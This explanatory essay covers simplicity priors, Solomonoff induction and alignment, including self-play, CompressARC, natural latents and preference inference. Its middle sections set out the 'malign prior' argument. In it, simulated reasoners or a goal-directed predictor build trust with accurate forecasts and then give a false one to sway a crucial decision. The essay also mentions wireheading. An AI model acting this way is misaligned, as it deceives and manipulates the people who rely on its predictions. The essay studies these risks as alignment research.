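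The researchers rewarded the generator for the learner's progress, much as in Schmidhuber's curious agent. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can make its output harder to predict by adding random bytes, which is the noisy television problem. In each round, they compared the change a sequence would make to the learner's weights with the change in those weights since the midpoint of training so far. The generator earned a high reward when the two changes pointed in similar directions. A sequence the learner had mastered would hardly change the weights, and noise would change them in no consistent direction, so both earned little reward.

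The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily as self-play continued. It could also learn new tasks from examples alone. After enough examples of strings and their reversals, it reversed new strings with almost 100% accuracy. Given examples of addition, it at first copied earlier numbers. After about four examples it began to get the lower half of the sum's bits right, and by eight it was also getting the upper half right.

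The most important result on whether a universal prior is enough came from a comparison network, which the researchers trained on programs drawn from a fixed simplicity prior, using the same machine. Under this prior, each extra instruction made a program 19 times less likely. The comparison network improved much more slowly and showed little ability to learn from examples.

The programs suggest why. The program +[.++] sets a number to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Both methods found sequences of this kind early. The table shows when the generator first produced some other kinds, and when the researchers would expect the fixed prior to produce them.

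| Kind of sequence | Example | First round in self-play | Expected first round with the fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 | About 105 |
| Multiply by a constant | 1, 3, 9, 27 | 256 | Over 53,000 |
| Add the previous two numbers | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 512 | Over 53,000 |

In 164 million programs drawn from the fixed prior, the researchers found none of the last two kinds.

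A theorem from Li and Teng helps explain why the mix of training data matters so much. Suppose a predictor's average log loss is η bits above the minimum, and no source of data is more than C times as common in the test as in training. The predictor's total squared error is then at most of order log C + C × η. With η at 0.01 bits, the second term is 0.1 when C is 10 but 10,000 when C is a million. If structures common in natural data are very rare among random programs, a network trained on random programs can score well in training and still predict those structures badly.

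These results count against the view that a universal prior is enough in practice. The prior would cover every program given unlimited computation, but with a realistic budget the system also needed a rule for which programs to prioritize. People supplied that rule after trying several on a small scale, and they added ten shorthand instructions to the programming language. They also chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which worked best on web text and DNA, so natural data influenced the system without directly changing its weights.

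The experiment was also small, using networks with fewer than 25 million parameters. Compared with the general method, artificial data from a more specialised source, random grammars with nested phrases like those of human languages, led to better predictions of text and code but worse predictions of images, music and speech.

Cowsik and colleagues separate what self-play can teach from what it cannot with the formula

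L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here L is the prediction loss, E is the part no learner could remove, and N is the size of the model. D_c is the amount of contingent information, or facts about a particular world or dataset. D_u is the amount of structure that many sources share, such as copying and nesting. The remaining letters are constants. Self-play can increase only D_u, so the term with D_c never shrinks, and the loss levels off at a higher value than training on natural data could reach. A learner might discover through self-play that sequences often repeat, but not how high a certain river rises in April. It would need outside data for that, though the data could come from a river gauge instead of from people.

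### Solving puzzles by compression

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that tests how well a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to produce the missing half of another pair. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a system that learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve.

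For each puzzle, CompressARC starts with a small random network and a code. The network turns the code into a complete set of grids, including a guess at the missing one. Training then adjusts both to minimise

bits in the code + bits needed to correct the known grids

For example, a 10-bit code that leaves 60 bits of corrections totals 70 bits. A 30-bit code that captures the rule and leaves only 5 bits of corrections totals 35, so training favors it. The missing grid can't be corrected, so the network fills it in from the code alone. The total doesn't count the network's weights, so it only approximates the length of a full program.

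In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the color of each side box depends on its direction from the center. After training, the code contained the positions of the lines and a table that matched each direction to a color. A person would need the same facts to describe the solution.

CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, with two guesses allowed for each. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition in which it won third prize for papers. Liao and Gu compare it with other methods, but the scores come from different sets of puzzles.

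| Method | What it learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a standard image network | The target puzzle | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The target puzzle | 20% |
| Brute-force search through rules | Nothing | 40% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a neural network | Training and test puzzles | 40.3% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |

The score for o3 dates from 2024, so the benchmark has not seriously challenged the largest models for some time. CompressARC is interesting because it learned from so little data, only the target puzzle. U-Net had the same data and solved almost nothing.

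It is harder to say how much of the difference came from compression, because Liao and Gu put a lot of effort into the network's design. They built it so that rotating or flipping the grids, swapping colors or reordering the examples would change the answer in the same way. CompressARC therefore does not have to learn that a rule for red shapes might also work for blue ones. They also gave it operations for particular tasks, such as shifting a pattern by one square. They did not train the system on the benchmark's training puzzles, but they used those puzzles to improve these features.

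CompressARC's failures also reflect its design. It can extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one, which Liao and Gu attribute to the operations in its layers. It solved 34.75% of the training puzzles and 20% of the evaluation puzzles. The designers' familiarity with the training puzzles could explain part of that gap, though the evaluation puzzles may be harder. People also made all the puzzles, using ideas such as objects, counting and basic geometry. CompressARC shows that compression can replace a large training set when people have built in the right symmetries. A version without those symmetries would be a better test of simplicity alone.

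### Why language models do not settle the question

Large language models are far more capable than any of these systems, and some researchers have described them as approximations of Solomonoff induction. Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock explored this idea for transformers in 2025. If this description is accurate, the success of language models might look like evidence that a system with a simplicity prior can learn almost anything.

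Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. A model that predicts a flood after heavy rain may have learned the connection from a hydrologist's report rather than from rainfall records. Human text contains the results of centuries of observation, along with the categories people found useful and their opinions about what is good. The model's success doesn't show how much of this a simplicity bias would have discovered unaided. To find out, researchers have to train systems without human text, as Bloem and Cowsik did. Their systems were much less capable than language models.

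Young himself points out another problem with the comparison in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. Solomonoff induction has no separate training stage, and joining all the training documents into one sequence would add information that isn't in any of them. If someone had sorted the documents alphabetically, for example, the predictor would learn to expect alphabetical order. The theory therefore describes training less well than it describes a trained model reading a prompt, and by then human text has determined what the model expects.

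The theory's guarantees also do not automatically carry over to real models. They apply to a model whose average loss is provably close to the ideal. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, notes that calling transformers approximate Solomonoff inductors does not establish that any model in use meets this condition. A low loss on some other collection of text does not establish it either.

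Suwandi also shows that small errors can become much larger when a system acts on its predictions. If an agent reaches some situations κ times as often as the system that collected its training data, its excess error in an environment of complexity K can be of order κ × η × 2^K. With η at 0.01 bits and K at 10, this is about 10 for a predictor that only observes, but about 1,000 for an agent with κ at 100. An agent that plans is likely to have a high κ in the situations its model gets most wrong, because it prefers actions whose results the model overestimates. None of the experiments in this section tested an agent acting in the world, so they provide little evidence about how well their systems would handle this problem.

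### Whether real data share the networks' bias

Given the no-free-lunch theorems, a bias toward simplicity is useful only if real data tend to be simple. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that data from many fields are simple, in the sense of having low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks are biased toward such data even before training. They found, for example, that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models with random weights tended to generate simple sequences. If real data and networks share this bias, a single general method could learn many subjects without new human assumptions for each.

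The experiments with artificial data partly support this, since a network trained only on the output of programs can predict music to some extent. The results of Mingard and colleagues also fit, since their networks lost accuracy on ordinary images as the simplicity bias weakened.

Sterkenburg accepts that these findings are interesting but objects to the link with Solomonoff. Mingard and colleagues describe their Lempel–Ziv measure as a proxy for true Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg replies that they found a match with one popular compression method. He doubts that calling it a match with "the" universal prior is useful or even clearly meaningful. He would rather researchers ask which data this particular bias does and doesn't suit.

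Mingard and colleagues have a partial answer, because other measures of complexity gave similar results. The match is also not trivial, because Lempel and Ziv published their method decades before anyone sampled these networks and couldn't have designed it to fit them.

Still, the other measures are computable too, and they could all miss the same patterns. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a 2026 paper, argues that any good general predictor will exploit visible repetition, so doing so is very weak evidence that it approximates Solomonoff induction. The failure of Bloem's transformer on six bits and their reversal also casts doubt on that approximation, since a very short program describes the pattern. On present evidence, Sterkenburg's description is safer. Networks have a useful bias toward certain kinds of simplicity, but nobody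 has shown that it extends to everything a short program can produce.

### An experiment that could decide

The two accounts make different predictions about rules that a short program can compute but whose outputs ordinary compressors can't compress. For example, a program could arrange twelve input bits in a ring, repeatedly replace each one with a simple function of itself and its neighbors, and return one of the final bits. Researchers could list each rule's outputs for all 4,096 inputs and keep only the rules whose lists Lempel–Ziv and similar methods fail to compress. They would then train networks on half the inputs for each rule and test them on the other half.

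| Type of rule | Errors if the bias follows ordinary compressors | Errors if the bias follows program length |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | Few | Few |
| Short program, but looks patternless | About half | Well under half |
| Coin tosses | About half | About half |

A network could also fail because it is too small to compute the rule. To exclude this, the researchers would first set the weights of an identical network by hand so that it computes the rule perfectly. They would also measure program length in several unrelated languages, because a match in only one would again be open to Sterkenburg's objection.

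Goldblum's argument covers real data as well as networks, so the same test would need records from nature, such as tides, earthquakes and the brightness of stars. Researchers would fix every setting using artificial data alone, then look for records that a search over programs compresses much better than Lempel–Ziv does. If networks predicted these records well too, and did better on those with shorter programs in every language tried, Goldblum's case would be much stronger. If they succeeded only where ordinary compressors do, Sterkenburg would be right that the bias is a particular one, and designers would still have to judge which problems it suits.

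## Whether the simplest predictive model would describe the world accurately and usefully

If a learner had an inductive bias suited to its world and found the shortest program that reproduces everything it has observed, that program would generate those observations, which is not quite the same as describing the world. Some researchers think its forecasts could fail when errors would do the most harm. Even if the forecasts stay accurate, people may be unable to state a goal in the model's terms.

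### Laws plus location

A program that reproduces a river gauge's readings by simulating physics has to generate a world and then find the gauge in it. The computer engineer Wei Dai, whom Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, divides the length of such a program into parts:

length ≈ K(laws) + K(starting conditions | laws) + K(location | world)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the cost of locating the observer once the program has generated the world.

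Locating the gauge's readings in space and time can take many bits. In a world with 10^24 planets, picking one takes about 80 bits. Picking a square meter of the Earth's surface takes another 49, and picking one second out of ten billion years takes 58. Those 187 bits lower the program's prior weight by a factor of about 10^56, and the program needs more bits to convert the water's height into the gauge's digital format.

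The program's total length matters, so simpler laws don't help if specifying the location takes at least as many extra bits as they save. For example, a very short program can print every finite string in turn. The gauge's record appears somewhere in its output, but specifying where takes about as many bits as the record itself. Programs for two gauges in one valley would have the same laws and starting conditions and differ only in the location they specify.

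Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, considers a learner that predicts what a person will type next. The learner's model could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from the beginning. The universe's first moments are probably easier to describe than the Earth's present state, although the person is then harder to find. Because the universal prior ignores running time, simulating billions of years before the person's birth does not make the model more complex. The simplest model might therefore be one that nobody could run. Xu's fourth candidate simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

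### Reasoners inside the programs

The fourth candidate comes from an argument that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made in a 2016 blog post. He called the universal prior "malign" because some of the programs in it may contain reasoners who want to influence whoever uses the forecasts. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some very short programs generate whole universes. One candidate is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules.
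2. Given enough time and space, intelligent life evolves in some of these universes and gains control of much of its surroundings.
3. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They infer that a universal prior used elsewhere would give noticeable weight to programs that print parts of their universe.
4. They look for people who base important decisions on such a prior, and simulate those people's world. They then write accurate forecasts of its observations in places that a short program would be likely to print.
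5. A program that prints those places fits the data as well as the true hypothesis does. At a crucial moment, the simulators write a false forecast and so change the decision.

For example, a dam operator might ask whether a gate will hold through the night. The simulators have matched every gauge reading for years, but they want the gate to stay closed, so they now predict that it will hold.

Xu argues that the false forecast need not make the program longer, unlike the switch from 01 to 1s in an earlier example, because the simulators' program contains no instruction to switch. Their decision to switch follows from their universe's laws, like everything else they do.

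### Which program is shorter

Programmers who compete to write short code have written the Game of Life in as little as 6 bytes, which Xu counts as about 4 bytes of information. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8 more bytes, and a rule for reading out one cell might take another 2. Xu roughly estimates the total at 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

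The simulators' program also has to single out our gauge, but it may need fewer bits to do so. A direct program could put its sensor anywhere, including inside a star or a cloud of dust, and needs extra bits to rule those places out. Simulators care only about observers whose decisions matter, so their program needs no separate instruction to exclude such places. The lengths below are invented, except for the 128 bits.

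| What the program specifies | Direct program | Simulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| The simulators' universe and where to read it | 0 bits | 128 bits |
| Our laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| An observer who makes important decisions | 150 bits | 0 bits |
| Which of those observers | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Total | 650 bits | 628 bits |

With these lengths, the prior favors the simulators' program by 2^22, or about 4 million to 1. If specifying an important observer took 106 bits instead of 150, the prior would favor the direct program by the same factor. Wyeth similarly compares the complexity of the simulators' physics with the number of bits needed to point to us directly, and can't say which is larger.

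Xu's figures don't settle the question either. Simulators might concentrate on one in a million to one in a billion of the possible reference machines, and on one decision in a thousand. That would save them 30 to 40 bits, but the lowest estimate for their universe is 80 bits. Xu adds that the observations behind an important decision probably contain at least a megabyte of information, so a thousand bytes is a small part of any program that fits them. But a difference of a thousand bytes changes the odds by a factor of 2^8,000.

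Dai's version is more favorable to the simulators. He supposes that their universe has the same laws as ours and differs only in its starting conditions, and that they build a trillion copies of our world. If pointing to one copy takes no more bits than pointing to the original, the copies together outweigh the original by a trillion to one. The argument depends mostly on that condition, which may not hold because the copies may exist only very late in the simulators' history, in places that take many bits to describe.

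### Motive and computing power

The simulators would also have to care enough about universes they can never visit to use computing power on them that they could use at home. Xu replies that the computing power needed is roughly fixed, while the number of universes they might influence is large. Rival simulators with opposite aims might cancel each other out, but a hundred equally powerful civilizations could each interfere with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely conflict. The simulators also can't observe which part of their universe a program prints, so they would have to guess, perhaps by writing the same message in many simple places.

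The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, pointing out that reasoners inside a program can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. The people they simulate could use only a computable substitute. A practical substitute would favor programs that run fast, and a program that evolves life and then simulates other universes is extremely slow. The simulators could therefore influence the true universal prior, which nobody can use, but would have little influence on the predictors people actually use.

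One reader replied that people often influence processes they can't reproduce. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answered that ignoring a small departure from an ideal can make a theory completely wrong. For example, the layer of slowed air next to an airplane's wing is very thin, but a model that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing wrong.

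The objection about speed seems the stronger of the two for any system that someone could build, but it doesn't remove the danger entirely. Xu reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs could be malign too. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a predictor and use the first adequate one found, and that predictor could spend some of its time pursuing its own aims.

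Readers of Wyeth's post discussed the same issue in April 2025. One proposed considering only programs below a fixed length and running time, which makes the learner computable and keeps a version of Solomonoff's error bound. Another objected that this would exclude any full simulation of our universe, so the best remaining program might be an efficient predictor with goals, which could wait any length of time before making a false forecast. The error bound wouldn't prevent this. For example, a limit of 1,000 bits on total error would allow fifty forecasts, at any point, that each give the truth a one-in-a-million chance.

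Wyeth once dismissed the malign prior argument but now takes it more seriously. Solomonoff induction excludes the possibility that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so being in a robot is an unexpected observation that it has to explain. Wyeth still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". One reason is that the simulators' program must also specify when to interfere. Each ordinary observation rules out programs that would have interfered by then, though the remaining ones could distort decisions for years.

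### An oracle that thinks it is in a simulation

The problem may not depend on the universal prior. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle that people consult during a dispute with aliens. They ask whether their president, ten years after going to war, will approve of the decision. The oracle reasons that simulations of such a moment are easy to run and probably far outnumber the real one. It therefore predicts what the simulators would show it, which they can choose to favor the aliens.

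Matolcsi's remedy is to ask the oracle for expected values instead of probabilities. Suppose the oracle is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, but the decision matters a million times more if the world is real. The real case then has a weight of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, against 0.99 for the simulated one, so the oracle should advise people as if the world were real. This is sensible, but someone has to give the oracle a utility function that specifies what matters and how much, even though the problem seemed to concern only prediction.

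### When a better model has no place for the goal

A forecast can also be accurate but hard to use. If a town wants to keep its valley dry, and the learner's model describes the world in terms of quantum fields, someone has to specify which states of those fields count as a dry valley.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses "ontology" for the states and objects that make up an agent's model. An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a better model in which its goal is no longer defined. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, so the agent can't simply apply its old definition.

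AIXI avoids such crises because its reward is part of its input, which stays the same when its model changes. de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the agent might resort to wireheading. He proposes a translation φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that the old utility function can score them:

U_new(state) = E[ U_old(φ(state)) ]

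Taking an expectation allows a new state to correspond to several old ones with different probabilities. The method chooses the translation φ, and a second translation in the other direction, to make the two models' behavior match as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give the same result as taking the action in the original model. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

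de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells, and a computer search finds this translation:

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 50% each |
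| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The fifth cell gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, as most people would expect. But if the original goal had been to stand in the third cell, the same translation would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the new third cell about 0.5. That would suit someone who wanted the agent next to the right end, but not someone who wanted it two steps from the left wall. Both reasons fit the original goal, and no one can tell from the models' structure which one the person had in mind.

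de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also needs both models in full, so it would be easier to give the agent a goal that any good model could express.

### Natural latents

Whether such goals exist depends on whether different models must contain some of the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a condition under which they do. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but their models may use different latents. Alice's latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

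- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container is approximately natural. We can determine it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the movements of the molecules in one chunk give us almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

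The theorem is that Bob's latent determines Alice's if Alice's is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition. Under that condition, Bob's latent accounts for all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's latent on their own, so it belongs to that shared information, and Bob's latent must contain it. For example, Bob might track every molecule and have no word for temperature, but anyone who understood his model could calculate the temperature from it.

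No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's latent would then be a function of his only if X₁ alone determines hers. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine Alice's latent too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. If the errors in the two conditions are ε_med and ε_red bits, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two majorities nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, so one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias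 therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit for a complete toss-up.

This lets de Blanc's temperature agent keep its goal if its quantum model makes the same predictions about the chunks of gas and accounts for everything they have in common, because that model then determines the temperature.

Many quantities have no such guarantee. Suppose two river gauges each read high half the time and low half the time, and agree on three days out of four. Neither reading determines the other, so the only exactly redundant variable is a constant. A constant doesn't explain why the gauges tend to agree, so no exact natural latent exists. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts, and somebody still has to find out which words refer to which latents. Temperature is a favorable case, but nobody has shown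 that "flood", let alone "fairness", meets the conditions.

### Whether trained networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that real networks arrive at similar concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. A representation here is the list of numbers a network produces from an input. The hypothesis is named after Plato because it describes pictures and texts as partial views of a single underlying reality.

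Researchers can test this by comparing neighbors. Suppose they have 1,001 pictures with captions, and give the pictures to one network and the captions to another. For each picture-caption pair, they list the ten other pairs whose representations are closest in each network. If the two lists share four pairs on average, the score is 0.4. Unrelated networks would score about 10/1,000, or 0.01.

Other measures compare the overall arrangement of all the items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that network size inflates the scores these measures give. Networks that use more numbers to represent each item look more alike by chance. Deeper networks also give researchers more pairs of layers to compare, and many studies report only the best match, which for networks with 24 and 32 layers is the best of 768 pairs.

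To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole search for the best layers, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence in overall arrangement then disappeared. Agreement remained about which items were neighbors, but not about the distances between them. They call their revised claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

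Junwon You, Mihyun Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that this comparison mixes up two differences, because the neighbor measure is local and ignores distances, while the others are global and depend on them. They therefore devised a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counts how many links the two networks share. After the same correction, agreement on this measure also generally rose with the networks' capacity.

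Agreement weakened when the lengths of the shared links also had to match. This test was strict, since at the middle of three settings its formula counts a link that is 10% longer in one network than in the other as less than 0.01% of a perfect match. The networks thus seem fairly similar in which things they place together, but much less similar in the exact distances between those things.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, is less encouraging. On a standard global measure, it reports a similarity of 0.864 for untrained networks with random weights and only 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity therefore came from the networks' common design, and training made them less alike. Size can inflate this measure, but that doesn't obviously explain the drop. Convergence was also concentrated in the stages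 that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. Two models may therefore process a question similarly but work out the answer differently.

Part of the disagreement is about what "similar" should mean. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats the rival hypotheses as different criteria that a pair of models may or may not meet. Its preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in models that satisfied the theory's assumptions, but several predictions failed in trained networks that did not satisfy them. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not agreed on what the representations converge to, and the measured similarity probably depends on the test data as well as the models.

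Shared human data could also explain the convergence. Such networks learn largely from people's photographs and text, so they may group things similarly because they picked up the same human categories.

### A vocabulary for goals

If AI systems shared concepts with one another and with us, people would still have to choose a goal, but they could state it once, in words like "flood" and "valley", and it would keep its meaning when a system improved its model.

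Agreement about neighbors might not be enough for this purpose. Two systems could both group floods with other floods but differ in how much worse they rate a two-meter flood than a one-meter flood. An agent that has to weigh flood damage against the cost of a dam needs to estimate how bad a flood would be, as well as classify it as a flood.

To keep human categories out of the data, researchers could train one network on satellite radar and another on rainfall and river levels from the same region, then apply the correction for chance similarity. If the networks' agreement still grew with their capacity, shared human data could not explain it. Researchers could also look for variables that meet the mediation and redundancy conditions in both datasets, and check whether these correspond to concepts people use.

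Comparing models with people would need different data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives from the Platonic hypothesis the prediction that larger models should match recordings of brain activity more closely if brains share the common representation. Models that predict the effects of actions matter most for an agent, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes whether they converge as largely unexplored.

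The most direct test would be to define a goal, such as minimising "flood damage", in one network's terms, translate it into another's, and have the second network search for plans that achieve it. Such a search tends to find unusual plans, for which the translation is most likely to be wrong. If both networks ranked even those plans the same way, a goal defined in one network's terms could safely be translated into the other's. If their rankings matched only in ordinary situations, people would have to check the translation whenever a system changed its model.

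## Whether simplicity can reveal what people want from what they do

People might not need to state their goals for an AI system to learn them. A learner with an accurate world model can predict what people will do, and what they do depends partly on what they want. If the simplest explanation of a person's behavior includes their real preferences, a learner with a simplicity prior would infer them. An AI system could then act on those preferences without ratings or instructions, with observed behavior as its only human input.

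Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want, represented as a reward, from what they do. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behavior that earns a given reward. Most methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a preference for simple explanations could replace that assumption.

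### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a rule for what to do in every situation:

π = p(R)

The planner p contains all of the person's good sense, forgetfulness and bias. The learner has to work back from the policy π to p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already has the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations she has never faced, so further observation can't help.

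Suppose Ann is in a hurry at a café and orders tea rather than coffee. Her friend knows that she prefers coffee but takes whatever the menu lists first when she is rushed. The table gives the friend's explanation and four others, each with the drink an assistant would bring Ann if it maximized the reward in that explanation.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Assistant brings |
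|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's | If rushed, take the first item; otherwise, take the best | 0 | 1 | Coffee |
| Indifferent | Order tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy | Take the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-greedy | Take the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| The friend's, reversed | If rushed, take the first item; otherwise, take the worst | 0 | −1 | Tea |

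All five explanations predict that Ann orders tea, so her order doesn't change their relative odds. Every possible reward function fits her behavior, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and follows π. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of the is–ought gap described earlier.

Some uncertainty about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling all of Ann's rewards would not change which drink is best for her. The learner can remove other uncertainty by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. But if the learner does not know Ann's planner, no number of environments is enough.

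The possible loss is large. Suppose the assistant knows only that one drink is worth 1 to Ann and the other −1. If it always brings tea, it may fall short of the best choice by 2, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, it falls short by 1 on average. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version in 2017, for agents whose reward signal may be corrupted. Whatever such an agent does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could.

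### Why the degenerate pairs are short

A planner that orders tea whatever the rewards are looks contrived, so we might expect a simplicity prior to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it need not. They call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate, and show that all three are close to the shortest description of any policy:

1. Take the shortest program that outputs some planner and reward that fit the policy.
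2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The program now has the policy π itself.
3. Add an instruction that wraps π in a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the planner is "follow π" and the reward is 0 everywhere. For the greedy pair, the reward is 1 for whatever π would do and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-greedy pair puts a minus sign in front of both parts of the greedy one.

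If the added instructions never take more than c bits, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest pair) + c

Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if it meets this condition. They argue that c should be small in any sensible language because, for example, the greedy planner needs only a short loop that compares actions.

Measuring complexity differently doesn't remove the problem. A measure that also counts running time still allows the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy alone. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. That requirement would still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest, because such mixtures can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

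### Why the reversed pair is about as short

The reversed explanation is the most dangerous because it contains just as much detail as the friend's. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so it does what p would do if every reward had the opposite sign. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Adding an instruction to flip two signs therefore turns a program for the friend's pair into a program for the reversed pair, and the same instruction turns it back, so the two complexities differ by at most c. On the reversed account, Ann hates coffee, and when she has time to think, she carefully orders the drink she likes least. An assistant that believed this would try to keep coffee away from her.

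The same near-tie between a utility function and its opposite appeared in an earlier section, where the learner had only river readings. Human behavior can't break the tie either, though it seems to be much better evidence about values, because both pairs predict exactly the same behavior.

Both proofs assume a reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in some languages the program for the friend's pair is the single digit 0 and every rival is extremely long. Also, if c is 100 bits, two pairs can be "close" in the proofs' sense even though the prior favors one of them by 2^100 to 1. The proofs therefore don't exclude the possibility that the friend's pair is the shortest, in which case a simplicity prior might pick it decisively.

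### Whether the true pair is longer

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair people would endorse is much longer than the degenerate ones, and they give three reasons.

Their main reason is that human bias is complicated. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner and reward would have to contain enough information to work out the size of this bias for each person and product. The degenerate pairs contain none of this information. Under the greedy pair, for instance, Ann never makes a mistake, so there is no bias to describe.

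They also argue that the policy doesn't determine which of its features are biases. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles is rational. Some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. A particular division into planner and reward would therefore reflect whoever made it as well as Ann. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to make this division without finding one.

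Critics have replied that none of this shows the true pair is longer than its rivals. The true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate Ann's behavior, which is complex too. If her brain combines wants with a flawed method of pursuing them, the shortest program for her policy might do the same. Each degenerate pair would then have to contain the true pair to produce her policy, and would be slightly longer. The extra information about bias doesn't have to add length either. A program that prints the first million digits of the number π contains a method for finding the next million, which the digits alone don't provide, yet the program is far shorter than the digits.

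The critics add that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events by laws applied to starting conditions, and that division also has degenerate versions, such as an empty starting state with a law that lists everything that happens. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. However, a physicist who only wants forecasts can use any division that predicts correctly, while an assistant needs the right one because it will try to increase whatever the division labels as reward.

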